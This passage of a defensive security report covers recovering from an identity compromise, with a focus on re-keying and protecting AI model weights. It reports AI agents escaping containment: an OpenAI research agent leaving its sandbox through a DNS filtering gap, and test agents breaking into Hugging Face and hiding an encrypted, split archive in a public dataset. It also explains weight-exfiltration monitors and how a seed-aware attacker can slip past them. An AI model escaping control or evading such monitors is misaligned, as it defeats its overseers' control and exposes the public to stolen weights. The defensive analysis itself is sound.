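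A search of the mailbox system in late January could have found it clean, because by then the danger was in the group's own copy of the mail. An estimate of *p* therefore has to include every usable secret in anything the intruder took. Staff have to search the stolen material for passwords, keys and links that grant access, and replace whatever they find, as Cloudflare did with its tickets and source code. Email takes longer because people describe passwords in ordinary sentences that a search tool may miss. Some of the secrets in it may also belong to customers, who need to be told quickly.

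### Salt Typhoon and the claim to be clear

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese espionage group that broke into American telephone and internet companies. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, counts at least nine major US providers among the victims, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The intruders targeted the phones of leading politicians, and Total Telecom reports that they also reached the systems telecom companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

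Total Telecom reports that in December 2024 AT&T said it had "no activity by nation-state actors in ...", and Verizon said it had "contained the activities associated with this particular incident". AT&T's statement does not indicate how likely an intruder still in the network was to act, or how likely the company was to notice. Verizon's is narrower because it covers only activity the company had already connected with the incident. CyberScoop quotes experts who object that such statements describe one point in time and ignore the many ways the intruders could get back in.

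Officials have been much less confident than the companies. The FBI could not predict when there would be a "full eviction", and the chairman of the US communications regulator said "We are still being exploited", according to a 2025 statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee. In December 2025 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said intelligence agencies gave him conflicting assessments of whether the group still had access. He believed it did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government* (2025).

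In February 2026 a senior FBI official told a conference that Salt Typhoon remained a broad threat to government and private companies (CyberScoop, 2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks* cites FBI figures of more than 200 targeted US organizations and 80 countries. Senator Maria Cantwell had asked AT&T and Verizon for documents showing how they had repaired their networks, and both refused.

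A House investigation in August 2026 added weaker evidence. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data center space or network connections in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. Internet traffic crosses many companies' networks, so this doesn't show that the carrier helped the group or that any American company is still compromised.

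The public evidence up to late November 2026 doesn't justify calling the nine companies clear, but it also doesn't prove that the group is still inside each of them, because the officials were mostly speaking about the industry as a whole. Independent reports like the one Cloudflare commissioned would help, though companies have some reason to keep technical details private while the group is active.

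T-Mobile seems to have done better. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) describes how the company searched for suspicious activity for months in 2024, found a compromised system in a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and sent its security chief and three colleagues to cut the cable. This certainly disconnected that system, but confidence that no others were compromised depends on how thorough the search was.

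### Cheap attacks and the chance of re-entry

The calculation above covers only a foothold that survived the repair. An intruder who has lost all access can still attack again, and AI models are making such attacks easier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported on December 1, 2026 that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

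AISI's cyber range has three Active Directory forests, for the company's office, management and research systems. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and antivirus-style protection on each machine. AISI did not plant a way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the models started with a computer on the network but no login, and had to obtain the password hash of the research domain's built-in administrator. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

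The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Zorz lists:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI system was responding to alerts.
- Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects logins held in memory, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
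- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pass off their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach the domain controllers without first breaking into an outer server.

The network was also small, with no real users, no cloud identity provider and none of the old systems most companies have accumulated. It isn't obvious how this affects the results, since old systems are often the easiest to break into.

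Because of the router mistake, the test is a poor guide to an attack from the internet but a better guide to what an intruder can do with a surviving foothold. An intruder who still controls one forgotten printer server after the eviction is in roughly the models' position, connected to the internal network but without a useful login. In the test, a model took control of a domain from there in less than a day for under $200. ANSSI's staged approach can involve leaving an intruder in less important systems for months while staff protect the core. The test weakens the case for doing this, and such a plan now needs people or software that respond to alerts at any hour.

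*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that advances in these AI models change the risk calculus for all organizations. For a recovering organization, the chance of re-entry can easily matter more than the chance of a leftover foothold. If, again for illustration, the chance of a leftover foothold is 0.07 and the chance that the intruder breaks in again within a year is 0.2, the chance of at least one is about 0.26, assuming the two are independent. Further searching for footholds could remove at most a small part of that total, so at that point it makes more sense to install updates, retire old systems and answer alerts faster.

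### Who approves reconnection

CISA leaves the decision to reconnect to an agency's senior leaders, who first receive an assessment of the remaining risk, including any risk the team has had to assume because it couldn't check. Agencies with a confirmed deeper intrusion also had to send CISA their own assessment of the remaining risk.

CISA expects agencies to monitor their systems closely in the hours, days and weeks after reconnection, to verify that all hostile activity has stopped. Agencies have to collect detailed records from their machines, starting with the most valuable, and watch both the office network and the cloud, especially powerful cloud accounts and service principals. CISA does not specify when this monitoring may end or how low the risk must be before an agency may reconnect.

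The head of the organization, or an executive who would have to answer for a second breach, should give the final approval to reconnect. The people who ran the repair are poorly placed to give it because they are exhausted, under pressure to get everyone working again, and would be approving their own work. They should write the assessment, and somebody who took no part in the repair should check it. The owner of an especially valuable system should be able to keep it offline even if the rest of the network reconnects.

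A useful statement of residual risk is short and specific. An invented example might read:

- We reinstalled all 60 domain controllers and 410 of 430 servers. The other 20 run the warehouse and have no connection to the rest of the network.
- We have no logs from before March 3, and the intrusion may have begun in January.
- We haven't examined 212 laptops, which can't connect until somebody has.
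- In a test last week, we detected seven of ten simulated attacks.
- We put the chance that a foothold remains at between 5% and 20%, mostly because of the missing logs.
- We will disconnect again if anyone uses a decoy account or if an administrator appears whom we can't explain.

The last item matters because leaders find it hard to take a company offline a second time. If they agree on the conditions in advance, the night shift can act on them without waiting for a meeting.

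Leaders can also use the estimate to decide whether another week of work is worthwhile. Suppose rebuilding the remaining servers would reduce the chance of a foothold before the watch from 0.3 to 0.1, which would lower the chance after a quiet month from 0.23 to 0.07. If the intruder's return would cost $40 million, the extra work is worth about $6 million, and the company should do it if another week offline costs less than that. For a hospital that is turning patients away, another week offline may cost far more, and reconnecting at higher risk with close monitoring may be the right choice. An organization should usually wait to reconnect if its main asset is a secret that it can't replace once someone has copied it.

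## Replacing the keys that protect model weights

Replacing every password and signing key won't let a lab recall model weights that an intruder has already taken. The lab can still prevent an intruder who returns from reading the weights by encrypting them with new keys. It can't safely create those keys until it has repaired the systems that decide who may use them.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024), is the usual starting point for protecting weights. It describes five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report is about preventing theft, but its account of where weights are stored and who can access them also helps a lab plan a recovery.

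### From a login to readable weights

A lab normally keeps its weights encrypted on disk, and a machine with permission decrypts them into its memory. An intruder therefore needs either an encrypted file and its key, or control of a machine that has already decrypted the file. A forged login can give the intruder many ways to get either.

| Route | What an intruder with a forged login can do | What the lab has to replace |
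|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Give another account access to the weights, or lift the limits on copying | Administrator accounts and workstations |
| Cloud accounts | Take over the account that owns the storage and the keys | Account owners, roles and access keys |
| Key-management service | Ask it to decrypt the keys to the files | Permissions, master keys and data keys |
| Storage | Copy encrypted files, or find one that somebody left unencrypted | Access keys, sharing links and the files themselves |
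| Training clusters | Submit a job that loads the weights and sends them out | Machine credentials and the cluster's own signing keys |
| Inference clusters | Read the weights from the memory of a running server | The same, and the server software |
| Build systems | Add code to the programs that load the weights | Build machines and code-signing keys |
| Outside hosts | Use access that the lab gave to a partner or contractor | Every key and login the lab issued to them |

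An intruder can steal the weights through the build system, a route that is easy to overlook. Suppose the intruder forges the login of an engineer who maintains the software that serves the model to customers. The intruder adds a few lines that send the weights to another server, then approves the change with a colleague's forged login. The build system signs the new version, and the inference servers install it. Those servers are supposed to decrypt the weights, so the log of decryption requests looks normal.

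RAND names five settings in which a lab must protect weights: training, research, the lab's own use of the model, the public service, and copies that another organization runs on its own machines. Research may be the hardest to trace. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) give users full access to the weights.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Being able to use a model is far from being able to copy its weights, but the case is a good reason to include other companies' logins in the search.

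Limits on output are weaker if they apply to each account separately, because an intruder who can forge many logins can combine their allowances. In one of RAND's examples, up to 50 approved researchers may each take 1 GB a month out of the machines that hold the weights. One dishonest researcher would need more than 160 years to remove a 2 TB file. An intruder who can forge all 50 logins would need 40 months, or ten months for a compressed copy a quarter of the size. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware to limit the combined output of the whole installation, for example through low-bandwidth cables, so forged logins can't raise the limit.

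### What rotating a master key leaves unchanged

Suppose each checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, has its own data key. A master key encrypts the data key, and the encrypted data key sits in storage beside the file. The key-management service holds the master key. When an inference server starts, it opens a checkpoint in four steps:

1. The server reads the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key from storage.
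2. It sends the encrypted data key to the key-management service, with a credential that identifies the server.
3. The service checks the server's permission, decrypts the data key with the master key and sends it back.
4. The server uses the data key to decrypt the weights into memory.

The master key stays inside the service, but the service releases the data key to anyone who can make the request in step 2. That person can keep the data key and use it years later on their own computer.

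Data keys are also tiny. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so the keys to 500 checkpoints fit into 16 KB. Another of RAND's examples is a server that holds the weights and can send out only 400 KB an hour. At that rate, an intruder would need about 570 years to copy out a 2 TB checkpoint but under three minutes to copy out the 500 keys. The intruder could easily steal every key and none of the files, then come back for the files or look for an encrypted backup in a less protected place.

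Routine rotation creates a new version of the master key. The service uses the new version to encrypt new data keys and keeps the old version to decrypt existing ones. The files don't change. Routine rotation is reasonable maintenance, but it does very little after an intrusion. In the table, D1 and M1 are the original data key and master key, and D2 and M2 are new. "Return" means to regain access to the storage and permission to request decryption.

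| What staff do | Intruder who kept D1 and returns for the file | Intruder who kept the encrypted file and returns for D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reads the weights | Gets D1 |
| Rotate the master key from M1 to M2 | Reads the weights | Gets D1, because M1 still works |
| Encrypt D1 under M2 and destroy M1 | Reads the weights | Gets D1, because M2 now opens it |
| Re-encrypt the weights with D2, but keep the old files and M1 | Reads the old file | Gets D1 |
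| Re-encrypt with D2, delete the old files and every copy of D1, and destroy M1 | Finds no file that D1 opens | Can't get D1 |

Only the last row works in both cases. If the intruder could request decryption at any point, the lab needs to generate new data keys, re-encrypt the files with them and destroy the old copies. Nothing in the table helps against an intruder who already has both the file and D1.

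Staff have to delete the old encrypted files, along with any earlier versions that the storage service keeps automatically. Destroying only the key is a common shortcut for deleting encrypted data, but it isn't enough here because the intruder may have a copy of the key.

Cloud services usually impose a waiting period of days or weeks before they destroy a master key such as M1, and an administrator can cancel the request during that time. Staff should therefore disable M1 as soon as they finish re-encrypting, and let the destruction follow. They should also check on the first day whether the intruder has scheduled the destruction of any master key, since losing one before re-encryption would make every checkpoint it protects unreadable to the lab.

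A lab can put off replacing a file's data key if logs that the intruder couldn't alter show that nobody requested the key during the intrusion. If anyone did request it, the lab can't safely wait even when every request looks normal, because a request made with a forged login looks like any other.

### The cost of re-encrypting everything

To re-encrypt a checkpoint, a machine reads the old file, decrypts it with D1, encrypts it with D2 and writes a new file. At 2 GB per second, a 2 TB checkpoint takes about 17 minutes. A lab with 500 such checkpoints would have to re-encrypt 1,000 TB.

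| Streams running at once | Combined speed | Time for 500 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 GB/s | 5.8 days |
| 10 | 20 GB/s | 14 hours |
| 100 | 200 GB/s | 1.4 hours |

The fastest option assumes that the storage can read and write 200 GB per second at the same time, and that the lab has enough clean machines to run 100 streams. It also needs another 1,000 TB of space, because staff should keep each old file until they have decrypted the new one and confirmed that the two match. These are modest requirements for a company that trains frontier models. If the lab has only ten clean machines in the first days, as it may, it should start with its most capable models. CISA expects an ordinary eviction to keep a network offline for three to five days, and even the slowest option takes little longer than that.

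### Finding every copy

Finding the copies is likely to take longer than encrypting them. At SL2, RAND accepts that a lab may have several untracked copies on its internal network, because researchers copy weights to other servers to work with them. The lab has to prevent or search for copies that break the storage rules, but it doesn't need a complete list. SL3 allows copies in only a few centrally managed locations. A lab that was at SL2 when the intruder got in may have to compile its first full inventory during the crisis.

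Some copies of the weights are easy to overlook. Inference servers may keep weights on local disks to restart quickly. Backup systems and cloud storage may retain old versions of files that researchers thought they had deleted. A crash dump from an inference server can contain weights in readable form, much as Microsoft first suspected that a crash dump had contained its signing key. Models fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular purpose need the same treatment as the original because they usually keep most of its abilities.

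Searching for a known file's fingerprint finds only exact copies, because compressing the weights, fine-tuning them or encrypting them with another key changes the fingerprint. Size is a better clue, since few other things in a company take up hundreds of gigabytes. Labs often split a checkpoint into many smaller files, however, and staff then have to check the size of whole folders.

Records can fill some of the gaps. The key-management service's log shows which machines opened each checkpoint, the cluster's job records show which programs loaded it, and network records show large transfers. An intruder may have edited any records the lab keeps itself, but the cloud provider's bill is harder to tamper with. If the bill shows 1,400 TB in storage and the inventory lists 1,150 TB, staff still have to account for the other 250 TB.

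An intruder who has a copy's old data key can still read that copy if staff miss it. RAND makes the same point about prevention, noting that a lab can secure its main system thoroughly and still lose the weights through a less secure copy.

### Keys in hardware

As with signing keys, a hardware security module can prevent theft of the master key but not its misuse. A lab that keeps its master keys in such a module still has to replace every data key that left the module during the intrusion.

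Confidential computing offers better protection. The processor runs a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory other software on the machine can't read. At SL4, the key that encrypts the weights is generated in the protected area and never leaves it. The protected area runs only code that the lab has specified, audited and signed, and that code outputs only the model's answers.

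Many systems also use attestation, in which the processor calculates a fingerprint of the program it is running and signs that fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built in. The key-management service checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs, and releases the data key only if it finds a match. An intruder who forges an administrator's login is still running an unapproved program, so the service refuses the request.

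But somebody has to maintain the list of approved programs. If the intruder used the lab's own approval process to add a program that copies weights, a machine running it will still pass attestation, because the program is on the list. After an identity compromise, the lab has to make a new list containing only programs it has rebuilt on clean machines. The new list should leave out older versions, even genuine ones, because an intruder may know a flaw in one of them.

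RAND warned in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs, the processors that run AI models, was still new and that existing versions didn't protect against physical attacks. The lab also can't replace the signing key inside the processor. If somebody extracts it, the lab depends on the manufacturer to revoke it, as Microsoft's customers had to wait for Microsoft to revoke the key that Storm-0558 stole.

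### Credentials that belong to machines

Most requests for data keys come from machines. A cluster may restart thousands of programs in a day, and each program needs a way to prove its identity.

According to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024), OpenAI built its research infrastructure on Microsoft's Azure cloud and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. A Kubernetes cluster can give each program a token signed with the cluster's private key. Anyone who copies that key can forge a token for any program on the cluster, including one allowed to decrypt weights. The key is therefore as dangerous as the federation server's token-signing key, but a team that specializes in directories may not know the cluster's key exists.

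Replacing this key on a running cluster is risky because a machine that the intruder still controls may receive the new one. It is cleaner to build a new cluster with new keys, then reinstall the old machines and move them across in groups. Staff should give each machine its new credential only after reinstalling that machine, and the credential should expire within hours.

Staff have to reinstall the physical machine, because a new virtual machine on a suspect host may also be compromised. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the company set its own AI agents to attack its containment, and that their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines. An intruder with similar tools might find such escapes too.

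Other machine credentials are scattered through the build system: passwords in build settings, keys that publish software and tokens that download it. As in any re-keying, staff should delete credentials they can't match to a working program.

### An order that follows from one rule

Keys should be replaced in an order that prevents any system that may still be compromised from creating, delivering or approving a new key. A new hardware module may create a secure key, but the intruder gets it if a compromised laptop delivers it. The intruder can also use the key without copying it if the module accepts approvals from people who sign in through the old identity provider.

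Replacing the keys has to start with a meeting in person, because the people who approve the build system's signing key can't prove who they are with their usual logins. Once they have approved that key, a trustworthy build system can supply software for the reinstalled machines. Only those machines may receive new data keys for the weights.

| Step | Why it can't come earlier |
|---|---|
| Verify about five people in person | Nothing comes before this |
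| Give them new laptops and physical security keys | Staff need to know whom they are giving them to |
| Open a cloud account that doesn't accept logins from the old identity provider | A suspect laptop could capture the new administrators' credentials |
| Create new master keys | An intruder in the old cloud account could give themselves permission to use them |
| Rebuild the build system and create its signing key | The signing key needs a safe place and trustworthy approvers |
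| Reinstall a small group of machines and give them new credentials | They need software from the new build system |
| Create new data keys and re-encrypt the weights | The machines doing this work handle readable weights |
| Rebuild the inference clusters, then the training clusters | They need the re-encrypted weights and new credentials |
| Restore access for researchers and outside hosts | Researchers log in through the main identity system, and partners may have been compromised too |
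| Delete the old files and destroy the old master keys | A mistake could destroy the only good copy |

Five people are enough to start with, and the group can grow later. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights. A lab that has kept to this limit can verify all 20 in person in an afternoon. If hundreds of people have permission to copy the weights, most should lose it.

Approvals should require signatures from several of the new physical keys, say three out of five, and the hardware module should check the signatures itself, so that a forged login isn't enough to gain approval. The cloud provider also has to verify the lab's identity when it opens the new account. The lab can arrange this by telephone or in person through a contact it already knows, because the intruder may be reading the lab's email.

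Staff install the first new build system by hand from the software makers' original files, because the lab doesn't yet have a trusted one to build it with. They compile the lab's own programs from source code they have reviewed, since the intruder may have changed that code months earlier. At SL3, RAND asks for a read-only, fingerprinted reference copy of all software that affects the security of the weights. If this copy predates the intrusion and the lab kept it out of the intruder's reach, staff can limit their review to changes made since the copy.

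Staff still have to use the old master key during re-encryption, since nothing else can open the old data keys. The rule allows this because it covers only new keys, and the lab already assumes that the intruder has the old ones. But from the first day, staff should cut the old storage off from every network except the one they use to copy the files out. Otherwise the old copies would stay exposed until the process ends.

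Much of this work can proceed while another team repairs the directory and the tenant, because the small core doesn't depend on either until researchers log in again. Those logins have to wait until the lab is satisfied that the intruder is out.

### What stops in the meantime

After the lab withdraws every machine's permission to request decryption, inference servers and training jobs that already have the weights in memory keep running until they restart. An intruder who controls a machine with the weights in memory can still read them, so staff have to stop these servers and jobs. Training then stays paused at its last checkpoint, and researchers can't load models.

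The public service is the hardest thing to switch off. A lab could keep it running on the old servers with tight limits on what leaves the network, but it would be relying on those limits to hold. A safer option would be to rebuild a small inference cluster first and serve an older model from it, preferably one whose theft would matter less.

OpenAI has shown that a leading lab can stop its most advanced work. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes how a research agent escaped its training sandbox on September 20, 2026. The agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that turns names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, while ChatGPT and the public API (the interface that other companies' programs use) stayed up. It planned a new training run instead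 of restarting the one involved.

Reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on October 1, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The story dates the incident to September 2, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) and the Chinese report both date it to September 20, so the earlier date is probably an error.

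OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models. OpenAI had also stopped some frontier models from running in its research clusters after a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Re-keying calls for the same workload-by-workload review, and each job should resume only when its machines, software and credentials are new.

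OpenAI paused both times to contain its own models, and neither account describes an intruder in its identity system. Its staff could presumably still log in, approve changes and send stop commands. After an identity compromise they couldn't rely on any of this, and the inference servers that OpenAI kept running in September would be suspect too. The September pause is good evidence that a lab can accept eleven days without frontier training, but it provides little evidence of how well the lab could work without trustworthy logins.

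TechSpot also reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. A lab that may have to stop its clusters while an intruder controls the administrators' accounts should be able to do it by hand, for example by following a list of which cables to unplug, and should practise doing so.

### What the standards say about recovery

RAND's security levels cover key storage at length but hardly address replacing keys after an intrusion. Their requirements still affect how hard the recovery would be.

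| Level | RAND's requirement | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Keys in a key-management service, with some copies of the weights untracked | Staff have to search the whole network for copies |
| SL3 | A few central storage locations, and no other work on machines that hold weights or keys | Staff have a short list of places to check |
| SL4 | Encryption key held only in trusted hardware | A forged login can't extract the key, but staff have to check every approved program |
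| SL5 | No way to recover a lost key | A mistake during re-keying can destroy the weights |

The clearest mention of recovery in RAND's security levels is at the lowest level, where the security team should be able to "recover from a rudimentary breach". SL2 adds money for incident response and staff on call at all hours. None of the levels explains how to replace the keys after an intruder has taken over the identity system. RAND deliberately left out planning for what happens after a model is stolen, so the omission is a limit of scope more than a mistake.

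Under the SL5 rule on lost keys, nobody can restore access once a key is lost, so an intruder can't persuade a help desk to do it. But the rule also means that if tired staff destroy the wrong key during the recovery, they can't get it back. A sensible compromise is to keep a second encrypted copy of the most important weights at another site, with its own key and key holders. Lost keys would still be unrecoverable, but losing one wouldn't destroy the model.

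Later work mostly extends RAND's levels or tries to make the highest one achievable. One RAND report applies the same approach to algorithmic insights, the research knowledge behind a model. New keys cannot protect these insights once somebody has learned them. Nevo proposes a national programme to protect AI systems from theft, malicious modification and sabotage in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The Institute for Security and Technology promises a draft standard, a roadmap and working prototypes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

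A first draft of an SL5 standard, version 0.1, is on the website of MATS, a research training programme, and is expected to change considerably. It concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The draft adds to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. That catalogue requires organizations to plan for incidents and for restoring their systems, but each organization has to work out its own order of steps.

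The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives developers advice on individual controls in 18 areas, from auditing to managing staff devices. Arranging the controls by area helps a recovery team check that nothing is missing, but the team also needs to know what to do first.

The labs' own documents are mainly about other dangers. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes the defences around its weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has a section on incident response, but it mostly covers model behaviour and misuse. Labs may well have detailed private recovery plans, since publishing them would also help an intruder. A lab without a plan will probably have to write one from general guidance on directories and cloud tenants, then rehearse it with one old checkpoint, a new master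 key and a few people barred from using their normal logins.

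## Finding out whether weights were copied or altered

New keys protect the weights a lab still holds, but they can't undo what the intruder already did. The lab has to investigate copying and alteration separately, because either can happen without the other. Copying leaves no mark on the file, so investigators depend on records of what people and machines did. They can detect an alteration by examining the file itself, if they have something reliable to compare it with.

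### Signs of copying

Suppose an intruder had access for 60 days, and the lab wants to know whether a 2 TB checkpoint left its network. The table lists the most useful records, assuming the intruder couldn't edit them.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Storage log | Which account read the checkpoint, when, and how much of it | A forged login attached to a job that really ran, or a copy on a server's local disk |
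| Decryption log | Who asked for the data key | Weights read from the memory of a server that had already loaded them |
| Network records | How much each machine sent, and where | Slow transfers, and data hidden in traffic the lab expects |

Investigators learn most by comparing storage access logs with the cluster's job records. If an account read every part of the checkpoint overnight, the job records should show a program that needed it. A read that matches no job is a strong sign of copying.

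The most reassuring result is a decryption log with no requests for that checkpoint's key during the 60 days, plus job records showing that no running server had the weights in memory. A lab might well find this for an old research model, but it won't for the model that serves its customers, which is probably the one most worth stealing.

### How slowly a thief can work

An intruder who spreads the transfer of a 2 TB file evenly over 60 days needs only about 3.1 Mbit/s, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream, so an alarm for sudden large transfers would not go off.

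The destination of copied data may not look suspicious either. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the agents encrypted a 16 MB private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site.

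Compression makes the transfer even smaller. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reduced a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After further training to repair the damage, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. They call this 16-fold compression, although from the usual 16 bits it is closer to 14-fold. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they infer this from how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not from a working restored model.

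| Copy of the checkpoint | Size | Average rate over 60 days | Time needed at 3.1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2 TB | 3.1 Mbit/s | 60 days |
| A quarter of the size | 500 GB | 0.77 Mbit/s | 15 days |
| A sixteenth of the size | 125 GB | 0.19 Mbit/s | Just under 4 days |

The last row is pessimistic for a lab that already stores its weights at 8 bits per parameter, because the same method would shrink that file only about sevenfold. Even so, investigators who look only for 2 TB of unexplained traffic could miss a compressed copy.

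### What an outbound limit can rule out

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) argues for limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The argument, like RAND's examples, depends on the weights being very large. After an intrusion, investigators can also use the limit as an upper bound on how much data left.

| Daily limit | Most that could leave in 60 days | Copies of the 2 TB checkpoint ruled out |
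|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 60 TB | None |
| 100 GB | 6 TB | None |
| 10 GB | 600 GB | An uncompressed copy |
| 1 GB | 60 GB | All three copies in the previous table |

The limit on outgoing data also has to leave room for the answers sent to customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. At that rate, a limit alone would delay a thief by about a day. The post proposes compressing the text before it leaves so that the lab can set a lower limit.

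Labs have begun to use such limits. Anthropic announced "preliminary" ones in May 2025, among protections aimed mainly at non-state attackers. It expected the limits to become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet that low. Since the July 2026 incident, OpenAI has been restricting outbound access from its research clusters and adding alarms for unusual volumes of data.

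*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard for RAND's highest security level, would enforce the limit on outgoing data in hardware, as RAND already asks at SL4. To save capacity, it suggests removing a model's working notes from its answers before they leave. The standard is a proposal for 2028 or 2029, and the limit works only if the weights are much larger than everything the lab needs to send out.

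An attacker with a forged administrator login may be able to raise a limit, so the lab also needs a trustworthy history of that limit before it relies on the table above.

This kind of calculation doesn't work for research ideas. RAND notes that they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, so low outbound traffic doesn't show that they are safe.

### Data hidden in a model's answers

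An intruder who controls an inference server can hide pieces of the weights in its answers to accounts the intruder owns. This traffic has the right format and goes to apparent customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced each answer. It also recommends letting a message out only if it matches an incoming request.

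*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a monitor of this kind on four models, with 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each model and type of attack. A language model usually has several plausible next words, and a random seed determines which one it picks. When the attacker didn't know the seed, every stream set off the alarm, typically within 15 answers, and no matching stream of honest answers did. An attacker who knew the seed could change a word only where two candidates were almost equally likely. Whether the monitor caught these changes depended on the model and on how fast the attacker sent data.

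An intruder who controls the server can probably read the seed, so the lab should expect the harder case after a total compromise. If the lab has stored its past answers and their seeds, it could still run the check over the whole 60 days. An alarm would be valuable evidence, but the lab could conclude little from the absence of one.

### What to assume, and whom to tell

Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models in its first disclosure of the July 2026 intrusion, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and said it was still assessing whether customer data was affected. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings cover only what the company examined.

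A lab should assume that its weights were stolen if the intruder could have read them in usable form and the lab can't show that the data that left was too small to contain a compressed copy. This rule will sometimes make a lab act on a theft that never happened, but missing a real theft is worse when the model is dangerous, because the lab's safety filters and account bans apply only to its own service. Someone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals. They can also search their copy for weaknesses that work against the version the lab still sells, so the lab may need to replace that version sooner than planned.

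Brown and colleagues recommend forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights themselves, which they found cheap and reasonably robust. If a lab marks the copy at each site differently, it can tell which site a leaked copy came from. This works only if the lab obtains the leaked copy, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to publish one.

The lab should tell its board about a suspected theft at once, then law enforcement, the national cybersecurity agency and any company that hosts the same weights. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement before finishing its assessment. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, the day it found signs that its agents were involved, and disclosed the incident publicly the next day. Laws and contracts may set deadlines, so the lab needs to involve lawyers early.

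The lab should state in the notice what it could and couldn't check. "We have complete network records for 41 of the 60 days and can't rule out a compressed copy" is far more useful to a government than "we have no evidence of theft".

### Comparing the weights with an earlier record

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to alter the file and keep the same hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the usual way to record hashes, a manifest that lists every file in a model with its hash.

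Staff recalculate the hashes of the weight files on a clean machine and compare them with a manifest made before the intrusion. They also look for files that are missing or that the manifest doesn't list. If the manifest was on a server the intruder controlled, a match doesn't show that the weights are unaltered, because the intruder could have replaced the manifest too. A lab can guard against this by printing the hash of the whole manifest, which is only 64 characters, and keeping it in a safe.

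The hashes should cover the decrypted weights, since re-encrypting a file changes its encrypted form. Staff can then hash and re-encrypt each checkpoint in one pass. Inference servers often use a converted version with fewer bits per parameter, which won't match the original's hash. The simplest solution is to delete the converted versions and make new ones from the verified original.

A matching hash shows that a weight file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash. If the intruder arrived in January and the lab made its manifest of hashes in March, the manifest may contain the hash of an already altered model.

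### What a signature proves

Many organizations sign the manifest instead of locking it away. The signature shows that the signer could use the signing key. An intruder with the same access can alter the weights and sign a new manifest, even if the key never leaves a hardware module. Signatures made before the intrusion are still useful if separate evidence, such as a dated copy held by another company, shows when they were made.

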